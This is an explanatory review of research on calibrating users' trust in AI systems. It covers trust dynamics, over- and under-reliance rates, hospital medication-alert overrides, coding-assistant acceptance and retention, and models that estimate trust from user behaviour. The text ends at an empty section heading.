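# Calibrating users' trust in AI from their acceptances and overrides

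## Trust, reliance and the two-way feedback loop

Trust calibration means matching people's trust in a machine to how well the machine performs. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) recounts that researchers took up the problem in the 1980s, after finding that users of early computer-based decision aids followed advice that was plainly wrong. AI assistants such as drafting tools and coding assistants change the problem because they can log each time someone accepts their output, rejects it or asks about it. Developers can then use that log to set how much the system explains, how often it warns, and what it tells users about its past performance.

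People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, on which much later work builds, opens with examples of both. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, however, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

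### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's belief that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Lee and See call it an attitude based on beliefs, and add that the user must be vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose if the system fails. Reliance is the observable act of depending on a system's output, whatever the user believes about it.

Trust and reliance often differ. In Lee and See's account, trust contributes to an intention to rely on the system, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Another may doubt the controller but use it anyway because they have even less confidence in their own skill. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little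 effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Researchers disagree about where trust ends and reliance begins. A widely used definition from organisational research, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes trust as a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party, which is much closer to action than a belief is. The choice of definition affects what a system can learn from users' clicks. Accepting a suggestion comes close to being trust if trust is a willingness to act, but if trust is a belief, an acceptance is only evidence of it, and sometimes poor evidence, since people also accept suggestions because they are tired or in a hurry.

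A system's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs the task at hand. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as trustworthy in a given scenario when it meets a particular user's requirements. For example, a translation tool can be trustworthy for reading a menu but not for understanding a lease before signing it.

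Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See plot the user's trust against the system's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. They add two properties that an average may not show. *Resolution* is how finely a user's trust varies with the system's capability. *Specificity* is whether the user's trust is in a particular function at the present moment, or only in the system as a whole over the long run.

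Suppose an assistant gets 95% of routine emails right and 65% of contract summaries. A user gives it equal numbers of each and expects it to be right 80% of the time on both tasks. This user's trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but it is too low for emails and too high for contract summaries.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley used the older terms misuse and disuse. They defined misuse as over-reliance that can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

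False alarms multiply when designers forget how rare the target event is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 cases, a detector that catches every fault but also misfires on 1% of sound cases will sound about eleven times per 1,000 cases, and ten of those alarms will be false. Operators who start ignoring the alarm are responding reasonably to what they have seen, but they will miss the real fault. Parasuraman and Riley call it "abuse" when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on the people doing it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so users are not always to blame when they rely on automation too much or too little.

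A single wrong acceptance does not show that a user trusts a system too much. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 98% of the time will accept wrong output one time in fifty. If checking every output would be worse than tolerating the occasional mistake, accepting everything may be the best policy available. Lee and See acknowledge that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be bad. Repeated wrong acceptances are much better evidence of excessive trust when they occur on tasks where a mistake is far worse than the effort of checking.

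Trust can also be too high. Lee and See tell designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, apply the same idea to questionnaires, treating the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. They surveyed 938 people who had watched short videos about police facial recognition or biometric payments. They argued that moderate-to-high trust is the healthy range, but did not compare anyone's answer with the accuracy of either technology. Complete trust in a pocket calculator is fine, so measuring the user alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated.

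### Why trust changes with use

Users gather evidence about a system as they use it. Lee and See sort this evidence into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). On the first day, a user may know the purpose from the product description but very little about performance.

That helps to explain why trust in machines often starts high. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) argue in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* that people tend to watch a stranger before trusting them, but commonly assume a machine is perfect until they see it fail. They give the example of ChatGPT users who trusted its output at once, although some of its references turned out to be invented. They think better performance can win back some trust after an error, but not the original blind faith.

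Lee and See also report a mathematical description of how trust moves, from earlier experiments on simulated process control. A first-order differential equation fits the changes fairly well. In its simplest form such an equation reads

$$\tau\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - T$$

where *T* is trust, *P* is the performance the user has observed, and *τ* is a time constant: the larger it is, the more slowly trust follows performance. If performance changes and stays changed, trust closes about 63% of the gap in a time *τ*. After a brief fault, most of the effect comes at once and the rest fades along an exponential curve. An equation of this general kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

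The simple form weights good and bad news equally, but people don't. Lee and See find that trust depends heavily on a system's worst behaviour, and that a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one, presumably because users can learn to work around a constant fault. Liebherr and colleagues cite work in which trust fell further after a drop in reliability than it rose after an equal improvement.

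It is less clear how far distrust spreads after a failure. In the process-control experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, by de Visser, Momen and colleagues, reports that when people supervised several unmanned aircraft and one was unreliable, they also checked the perfectly reliable ones more often. Telling them how reliable each aircraft was improved their calibration but did not remove this spillover. An AI assistant that does many jobs through one chat window gives users few cues for telling its functions apart, so spillover seems more likely there, though neither set of experiments tested such an assistant.

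Trust also affects what evidence a user gets. People can watch a system that highlights possible targets without depending on it, but they can see how an automatic pump controller behaves only by letting it run the pump. An operator who distrusts the controller switches it off and learns nothing more about it. Lee and See argue that small differences in initial trust can therefore lead one person to full automation and another to full manual control of the same machine.

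### Why a fixed label falls behind

Telling users at launch how reliable a system is does some good. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of a combat identification aid, in which participants who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than those who did not. Lee and See review another experiment, in which pilots divided their attention better between raw data and a flight-path predictor once they knew that the predictor was not fully reliable.

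Reliability varies by task, as with the emails and contracts above, so a label with one figure for the whole product will be wrong for most of what people do with it. Liebherr and colleagues point out that trustworthiness also changes over a system's life, through modifications, repairs and ageing hardware. A hosted AI model can change faster, since its provider can replace it overnight without changing the interface. The new version may be better at one task and worse at another, and the launch label will be out of date for both.

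A warning that appears on every answer is also, in effect, a false alarm whenever the answer is right, and Lee and See note that people respond more slowly to warnings once false alarms occur. "This assistant can make mistakes" is true of every output, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

### The loop in five steps

The alternative is to let the system's messages change with experience. That creates a loop:

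1. The system gives an output, such as a paragraph, a diagnosis or a block of code.
2. The user accepts it, overrides it (by rejecting, reversing or replacing it) or queries it (by asking for reasons or checking a source before deciding).
3. The system records what the user did.
4. The system changes what it shows or does. It might lengthen an explanation, add a warning, report its past accuracy, or hand a task back to the user.
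5. The user updates their trust, in light of what the system showed and how the output turned out, and brings that trust to the next output.

Lee and See's model is already a loop: trust guides reliance, and reliance gives the user information that changes their trust. But only the person adapts in their model. They stress that trust between people is symmetrical in a way that trust in machines is not, because each person is aware of the other's trust and behaves accordingly. Steps 3 and 4 restore some of that symmetry, since the system now roughly estimates the user's trust and acts on that estimate. De Visser and colleagues call the ideal version "mutually adaptive trust calibration", in which human and machine continuously adapt to each other to improve both trust and the team's performance. They present it as a goal that still needs new models and measures, and acknowledge that attempts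 to repair or dampen trust do not always work.

When the user and the system are both learning from each other, each one's evidence is harder to interpret. If the system shortens its explanations and the user then asks fewer questions, the user may trust it more, or the shorter explanations may leave less to ask about. Likewise, if the user sees fewer warnings this week, the system may have improved, or it may only have responded to last week's clicks.

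Lee and See warn that when trust lags behind a system's real capability, the delay makes reliance unstable. If a system adjusts its warnings every day but the user's trust takes weeks to shift, the system could keep adjusting them long after it has done enough to correct that trust.

### A month with a coding assistant

For example, a programmer might use a coding assistant for a month, mostly to write database queries and unit tests, which check that code behaves as intended. In the first week, the programmer reads everything. The assistant proposes code (step 1). The programmer accepts nearly all the tests, rewrites about half of the queries, and often asks why a query is written the way it is (step 2). The assistant logs all this (step 3) and infers that the programmer trusts its tests and doubts its queries, although scoring such a log is hard. It stops explaining the tests and attaches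 a warning to every query (step 4). The programmer notices that the tests no longer come with explanations and have caused no trouble, and starts to skim them. The warnings confirm the programmer's suspicion of the queries (step 5).

So far the loop has worked well, because the programmer has focused on the queries, which were poor, rather than the tests, which were good.

In the third week the provider updates the model. The new version writes much better queries, but some of its tests now pass whether or not the code works. The programmer no longer reads the tests closely and accepts them at the same high rate as before. The model's queries still carry warnings, and the programmer still rewrites many of the queries, including correct ones. By the end of the month the programmer over-relies on the tests and under-relies on the queries, but the acceptance rates are much the same as in the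 first week, when both habits made sense.

The feedback loop can entrench over-reliance. A user who has stopped checking keeps approving the system's outputs, and the system may then show even fewer warnings. The loop can also distort what users learn about the system, because they learn partly from explanations and warnings that it has already adjusted to their past behaviour.

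## What acceptances, overrides and queries reveal

The programmer in that example accepted tests at about the same rate before and after the tests got worse. An acceptance rate can't show such a change because it doesn't measure whether each suggestion was right. To judge how well someone relies on a system, an evaluator has to check correctness separately, and can then sort each decision into one of four cells by whether the suggestion was right and whether the person accepted it.

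| | System was right | System was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepted | Appropriate acceptance | Over-reliance |
| User overrode | Under-reliance | Appropriate override |

Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, describe the ideal in the same terms: people follow the system when it is correct and disregard it when it is not. Two rates measure how far a user falls short of that:

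$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong suggestions accepted}}{\text{all wrong suggestions}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{right suggestions overridden}}{\text{all right suggestions}}$$

Suppose a system is right on 900 of 1,000 suggestions, and two users, Ana and Omar, each accept 900. Ana accepts the 900 right ones. Omar accepts 810 right ones and 90 wrong ones. Suppose also that every override turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, as it does when a question has only two possible answers.

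| | Ana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 900 | 810 |
| Right suggestions overridden | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong suggestions overridden | 100 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance rate | 0% | 90% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 10% |
| Final accuracy | 100% | 82% |

Omar accepts 90% of the right suggestions and 90% of the wrong ones, so his choices don't depend on whether a suggestion is right. Someone who rolled a ten-sided die for each suggestion and overrode the system whenever it landed on 1 would do equally well on average. Omar would do better if he accepted every suggestion, because he would then be right 90% of the time.

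Only 10% of what Omar accepted was wrong, but he accepted 90% of the system's errors. The second figure better predicts what will happen when the system makes a mistake, because it is a share of the system's errors rather than of everything he accepted.

In open-ended work, overriding the AI may not change whether the result is correct. A programmer who rejects a faulty function can write another faulty one, so the accuracy of the final result would need a separate check.

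A third measure, the *switch rate*, is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer. To measure it, users must answer before they see the system's answer. If a user's first answer differs from the system's in 150 of 1,000 cases, and the user switches in 60 of those, the switch rate is 40%. The user's final answers match the system's 91% of the time, but in 850 of those cases the user had already given the same answer. The switch rate isolates the system's influence, though evaluators still have to check whether the user switched to right answers or wrong ones. Evaluators can measure it for few deployed assistants, since people often turn to an assistant to avoid working out an answer themselves.

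### What an acceptance can mean

Someone may accept a suggestion after checking it, because a deadline is close, or out of habit. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, looked for ways to tell careful acceptances from careless ones. They gave 55 introductory programming students a code-completion tool that occasionally suggested a deliberately unsuitable line, such as one that counted down where the student needed to count up. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions also accepted many more of the unsuitable ones. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly.

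Part of that correlation is automatic, since accepting a trap counts as an acceptance. But a student who read every line could have accepted most of the good suggestions and none of the traps, and the strength of the correlation suggests that few of the heavy accepters did this.

Falling for traps correlated only weakly with the number of tests passed (−0.17). Students who ran their code more often tended to fall for more traps. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some of them accepted suggestions quickly and then ran the code to check it. A log that ends when the student presses Tab to accept a suggestion doesn't include this checking.

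Decision time is just as ambiguous. The students took 12.2 seconds on average to react to a suggestion, with individual averages from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds. Those who took longer fell for somewhat fewer traps but did slightly worse on the task. Fast decisions can come from haste or from expertise, since an experienced programmer may recognise a bad suggestion at a glance, and slow ones can come from careful thought or confusion. Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single measure reliably captures critical engagement.

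Even the count of acceptances depends on what counts as accepting. Hutchison and colleagues class a suggestion that a student accepts and immediately edits as a rejection. Based on their averages, students accepted about 25% of suggestions under that rule, but the figure would be about 50% if edited suggestions counted as accepted.

### What an override or a query can mean

People override a system when it has made an error, when they would have done the job differently, or when they know something it does not. Edits after acceptance are partial overrides, with the same mix of causes. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, used a language model to classify developers' edits to code they had accepted from an AI tool. About 56% changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality, 10% customised details such as variable names, and 9% removed the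 suggestion. Renaming a variable is a matter of taste, so it is weak evidence of the system's accuracy. A change to what the code does could correct an error or implement the developer's next idea.

Ignored suggestions are even harder to classify. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, a 2026 paper on when an editor should offer suggestions, defines a "cancel rate" that counts only explicit dismissals, in which the developer presses the escape key, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. It leaves out suggestions that developers ignore by continuing to type. This seems wise, because someone who keeps typing may never have read the suggestion.

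A query may mean that the user doubts the system's answer, but a user who asks "why?" may also agree already and want to learn. Visser and colleagues draw on psychological research that treats trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so a person can be high in both, relying on the system while watching for its mistakes. A user who often accepts the system's answers and often checks its sources would fit that pattern, and a system that treated every check as a loss of trust would misread that user.

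Queries also vary in quality. In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) had 12 children aged 8 to 10 play a biology game in which an AI agent gave a partly wrong suggestion. In the 11 usable sessions, one child accepted the suggestion, three looked for evidence and five questioned it. Of those five, three explained the conceptual mistake, one pointed to evidence in the game, and one disagreed without a clear reason. All four children whose agent spoke like a friendly partner questioned it. With a more tool-like agent, two children looked for evidence, one questioned the agent and two made no choice. The groups were tiny, but the result raises the possibility that an assistant's manner could affect how many queries it gets without affecting trust.

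Opening a cited source is probably better evidence that a user checked an answer than asking the assistant whether it is sure, because the source is independent of the assistant. But a click does not show that the user read the page or that the page supported the answer.

### Medication alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. Much of it follows fixed rules and has little in common with a modern AI assistant, but it provides valuable evidence because researchers have reviewed patients' records to judge whether doctors were right to override the alerts.

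Doctors override most medication alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found that prescribers at one Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023.

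Reviewers disagree widely about how many of these overrides are mistakes. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the share judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. An older review by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found a similar spread. Depending on the study, reviewers approved of 63% to 100% of allergy overrides and 0% to 95% of drug-interaction overrides. A high override rate therefore shows very little until someone examines the alerts.

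In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged 382 alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul, along with the doctor's response to each. Their judgments fill in the four-cell table for all but six cases, which they could not decide.

| | Alert was appropriate | Alert was inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
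| Doctor accepted | 13 | 8 |
| Doctor overrode | 15 | 340 |

Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and 96% of those overrides were justified. They accepted only about 2% of the inappropriate alerts, so over-reliance was rare. But they overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate ones, an under-reliance rate of 54%. An administrator who saw only the override rate might tell doctors to take alerts more seriously, when the larger problem was that over nine in ten alerts were wrong for the patient. The 54% is a rough figure because it comes from only 28 alerts, and the researchers deliberately chose types of alert that doctors often overrode.

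Park and colleagues also show why later reversals matter. The hospital's log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but in about 155 of those cases the doctor had cancelled the order and then issued the same prescription for the same patient within 48 hours. Park and colleagues reclassified these cases as overrides.

Before that correction, doctors appeared to choose at random, since 7.7% of the alerts they accepted and 7% of those they overrode were appropriate. After it, the figures were 62% and 4%.

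The under-reliance rate also depends on what counts as a "right" alert. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists at a German hospital checked 647 alerts, most of them severe. They judged 535 correct in content, but only 105 of those relevant to the patient. For example, a warning that two drugs together can raise potassium levels may be correct but irrelevant to a patient whose potassium is normal. A doctor who acted on only those 105 alerts would have an under-reliance rate of 80% if "right" meant correct in content, and 0% if it meant relevant to the patient.

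The reasons doctors give for overriding an alert can be unreliable. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that the two most common reasons at a Saudi hospital were "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust the dose as recommended", which together accounted for about 60%. If these reasons are accurate, most of these doctors were following part of the advice while the system recorded a rejection. But physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to get past the alert.

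The Alabama figures also show how hard it is to separate habit from good judgment. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same rate as for milder ones, which looks like habit. But 70% of all alerts concerned a drug the patient had received before, usually after the hospital had recorded the allergy. Many overrides may therefore have been sensible, though the same doctor could also have been overriding alerts out of habit.

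Override rates fall when alerts fit the situation better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings for patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Prescribers accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and about 96% when the patient had not. Knowing how a patient had fared on the drug could justify an override, but the log does not record what the prescriber knew.

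The design of an alert also affects what people do. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital used different alert levels for different kinds of problem, so the alert's design does not explain the whole gap. But if a doctor cannot easily dismiss an alert, complying with it is poor evidence that the doctor trusts it.

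Finally, the log can be wrong. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. When the researchers checked 65 of the overrides by hand, the records agreed in only 88% of cases because some alerts were missing from patients' charts.

### Accepted code that does not last

Makers of coding assistants have used acceptance as a measure of success for years. The rates are often modest. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) notes that developers at the software company ZoomInfo accepted about a third of GitHub Copilot's suggestions. GitHub had an early reason to favour the measure, because in its *Research* (2022) acceptance rate matched developers' own sense of their productivity more closely than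 the number of suggestions they retained did.

Developers can feel productive without getting code worth keeping. GitHub later concluded that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, it now also optimises for the number of characters that developers accept and keep.

Retention can differ a great deal from acceptance. Liang and colleagues tracked completions accepted by 1,141 developers, who abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. An acceptance log would record all of these as successes. Developers tended either to keep a completion almost whole or to delete it, and 21% of their first edits removed the completion. The figures cover only completions whose later history the researchers could trace. The completions came from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better.

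Coding agents, which write and change code over many steps, also produce a lot that users discard. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers and found that 59% of the code the agents produced survived into the users' commits, the versions that developers save to a project's history. This figure is not comparable with the 69% of completions that outlasted the first 15 minutes, because it is a share of code rather than of completions, and the two figures come from different tools and cover different periods.

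Agents' code seems to last better once it has passed review. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines that developers had merged into 215 open-source projects, and found that people did not modify agents' code sooner than human code. Reviewers could reject the worst code before it was merged, so this result does not conflict with much of the agents' code being discarded earlier.

Even this comparison depends on how researchers define survival. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes earlier studies that tracked individual lines, whole files, or only the file that changed most. One found that human commits kept all their added lines slightly more often than commits from any agent it covered. Another found that developers most often changed AI-generated files to extend features and human-written files to fix bugs, so a later change does not always mean the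 original code was faulty.

Tracking whether users later edit or keep code shows more accurately whether they really accepted it, as the 48-hour rule did for the doctors in Seoul. It does not show whether the code was correct, because faulty code can survive for months if nobody checks it, and developers delete sound code when their plans change. Tests and careful review can provide that information, and they are most informative when they include code the user had no particular reason to doubt.

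### When there is no known right answer

The four-cell table works only if someone can tell which suggestions were right. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that this is impossible for many important decisions.

In one hypothetical example, a hiker reaches a fork in an unfamiliar trail, with fog on both paths and a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. This would count as an appropriate acceptance in the table, but we would learn almost nothing from that about whether the hiker made a good decision.

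Benk and Sokol use decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, the decision maker can list the possible situations and consequences and can, at least in principle, learn how likely they are. In a large-world problem, the list is incomplete, and more information cannot always complete it. Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration suits small-world problems, but they object that researchers have applied it to fields such as medicine, law enforcement and investment without checking whether its assumptions still hold.

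One assumption is that there is an oracle, an authority that can declare the output correct or incorrect. Someone at a fork can check a map to see which path is shorter, but has no way to check there which path will avoid an injury.

Calibration also needs a stable reference point, but advice can move it. Suppose the hiker set out to enjoy the view, but the tool's advice mentions speed so often that the hiker starts to care about arriving early. The advice now looks better by the hiker's own standard, but only because the tool helped change that standard.

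The options and goals must be fixed too. The tool compared two paths, but the hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Following a tool's advice is a form of delegation, which Benk and Sokol treat as one of several strategies for dealing with uncertainty, such as rules, routines and small steps. They want AI systems to help people choose a strategy and work out their goals, as well as pick an option, but a log of acceptances and overrides covers only the choice of option.

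Benk and Sokol propose judging decisions by the quality of the decision process. They concede that this is hard to adopt because people naturally judge decisions by their outcomes, and most would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning behind it.

Another reply is that calibration only needs better mathematics. A 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues measures reliance against an ideal decision maker who knows the value of every outcome and updates beliefs rationally. Benk and Sokol answer that such a framework works only when the decision problem is already settled, which they dispute. They also cite work by Hullman and colleagues, who show that experiments often leave the decision problem underspecified and conclude that studies without a framework of this kind should count mainly as descriptive. Benk and Sokol object that this would exclude the decisions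 that most need study. They argue that researchers use calibration beyond its proper scope, not that trust is irrelevant.

The hospital evidence supports them up to a point. The German alerts were often right about the drugs but irrelevant to the patient, and the Seoul reviewers' agreement about the doctors' responses was only fair by the usual statistical standard. Yet they reached a verdict in all but six of 382 cases. Treating a patient is open-ended, but it involves many narrower questions that experts can answer well enough to catch serious mistakes.

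Over-reliance and under-reliance rates make most sense for narrow questions whose answers can be checked. If someone asks an assistant which of two jobs to take and follows its advice, no reviewer can confidently say whether the user was right to accept it. But a reviewer can check whether the assistant stated the two salaries correctly and, if it didn't, whether the user noticed.

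## Estimating a user's trust from behaviour

One acceptance or override is weak evidence of what a user believes, but a system that adjusts its warnings to a user's trust needs an estimate of that trust. Researchers have therefore built models that turn a history of use into a running estimate. The models use different evidence, and few researchers have checked whether these estimates agree with the trust users report.

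### Counting successes and failures

The simplest model keeps two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones, and estimates trust as

$$T = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its mean, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is the estimated trust. The model adds a weight to *a* each time the system succeeds and a different weight to *b* each time it fails. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the user's attitude before first use. Their ratio sets the initial trust, and their sum sets how much evidence it takes to change that trust.

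Suppose *a* and *b* both start at 2, so trust is 0.5. Ten successes with a weight of 1 raise it to 12/14, or 0.86. One failure with a weight of 3 then lowers it to 12/17, or 0.71, and it takes 18 more successes to get back to 0.86. If the same failure had come after 100 successes, trust would have fallen only from 0.98 to 0.95.

Guo and Yang chose this form because it fits earlier findings that failures usually change trust more than successes do, and that trust becomes more stable with experience. The differential equation in Lee and See's review doesn't capture this stabilising effect, because trust closes the same share of the gap per hour however long someone has used the system.

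The model also implies that if a user gives failures more weight than successes, their trust will settle below the system's real success rate. For example, if a system is right 90% of the time, and successes have weight 1 and failures weight 3, trust settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. But trust on a scale from "not at all" to "absolutely" is not a probability of success, so it is unclear whether 0.75 is too low.

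Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The drones flagged possible threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after every trial. The model learned each person's starting totals and weights from the other 38 people and from that person's own ratings on the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, though Guo and Yang had removed those models' behavioural inputs so that all three used the same data. With a rating only every 25 trials, the Beta model's error rose to 0.085.

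Apart from those ratings, the model's only input is whether the system succeeded, so it doesn't use acceptances or overrides. In the experiment, participants learned the outcome within seconds, but an AI assistant often never learns whether its answer was right. The model also assumes that reliability stays constant, which was not true of the coding assistant whose provider updated it in the third week.

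### People whose trust does not move smoothly

The model fits some people much better than others. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, ran a similar drone experiment with 130 people and a detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. They grouped participants by their average trust and by how far their trust differed from the model's predictions. The model predicted trust closely for 91 people, with an average error of 0.057. Another 25, whom they call disbelievers, had low trust throughout. The remaining 14, called oscillators, had trust that swung so widely that the model's average error was 0.243.

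A behaviour log would have revealed the disbelievers, who followed the detector unchecked on only 18% of trials. The oscillators would have been harder to identify because they followed it unchecked on 40% of trials, almost the same as the 42% for people whose trust changed smoothly.

Even users whose trust seems to change smoothly may change it less smoothly than the model implies. The Beta estimate changes after every outcome, but people's reported trust often doesn't. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy from 0 to 100. The estimate didn't change in 67.3% of cases.

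On average, these estimates moved about half as far as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The estimates that did change moved about 95% as far as they would have under the rule. A model that adjusts trust slightly after each outcome could match the overall average while being wrong about most individual moments. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged answer does not prove an unchanged belief, because people also round their answers, ignore small shifts and get tired of the question.

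### Hidden trust states

Another family of models infers users' trust from what they do. A hidden Markov model assumes that a user is always in one of a few unobservable trust states. Each state has its own probability of acceptance, and the user may move to another state between tasks.

Suppose a user accepts 90% of suggestions in the high-trust state and 50% in the low-trust state, and the system initially gives each state a 50% probability. One acceptance raises the probability of high trust to 64%. One override would instead lower it to 17%, a bigger change, because overrides are rare in the high-trust state. Five acceptances in a row raise it to 95%, provided the user stays in the same state throughout.

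*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) adds more inputs to such a model. The user's starting state depends on their background and the first task. Later moves between states depend on the current task, how serious a mistake would be and how the last decision turned out. The same factors can also affect acceptance directly.

The model was tested on 245 online workers who judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker did 20 tasks with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them, and learned the correct answer after each one. A version with three trust states predicted individual decisions better than five alternatives, including machine-learning methods that did not represent trust and a model in which people weigh the costs and benefits of accepting. In the fitted model, someone in the highest trust state who had just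 accepted a recommendation was about 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if the recommendation proved right than if it proved wrong. All three states were more stable when mistakes cost more.

Li and colleagues ranked their model's three states by how often workers in them accepted the AI's advice, and labelled them low, medium and high trust. They never asked the workers how much they trusted the AI. The states may well reflect trust, but the model would predict acceptance just as well if they reflected workers' doubts about their own judgement.

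Guo and Yang did not use behaviour to predict reported trust, and Li and colleagues predicted behaviour without measuring trust. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, linked behaviour to reported trust. Their participants supervised a simulated robot that picked objects off grocery shelves, and could take over when they expected it to fail. The model inferred high or low trust from these takeovers and from the difficulty and outcome of each pick. Its estimates corresponded to participants' trust ratings. A robot that used the estimates to decide when to ask for help also performed better than one that did not account for trust.

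This is the most encouraging result for estimating trust from behaviour, but the setting was favourable. The robot always had information about how difficult the pick was, and the supervisor could see whether it succeeded. The model also counts every takeover as a bad experience, because the supervisor must have expected a failure. After a takeover, nobody finds out whether the robot would have succeeded, so the model treats needless and justified takeovers the same.

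Developers can also ask a language model to estimate a user's trust from the log. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) gives a prompt for rating how much a simulated user would trust an agent, based on the interaction so far. The rating covers qualities such as how predictable the agent seems and whether the user has faith in it on untried tasks. Unlike a count of overrides, a language model's estimate can take account of how a user words an objection.

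An AI model's ratings of a user's trust may not be repeatable. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three models rate the same call-centre conversations several times, and only 31 of 213 measures met their standard for reliability. Some of the others were still useful when averaged over many conversations, but a system that adapts to one person in real time needs each individual score to be repeatable. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent, but consistent scores can still be wrong.

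### CRiDiT: comparing trust with trustworthiness

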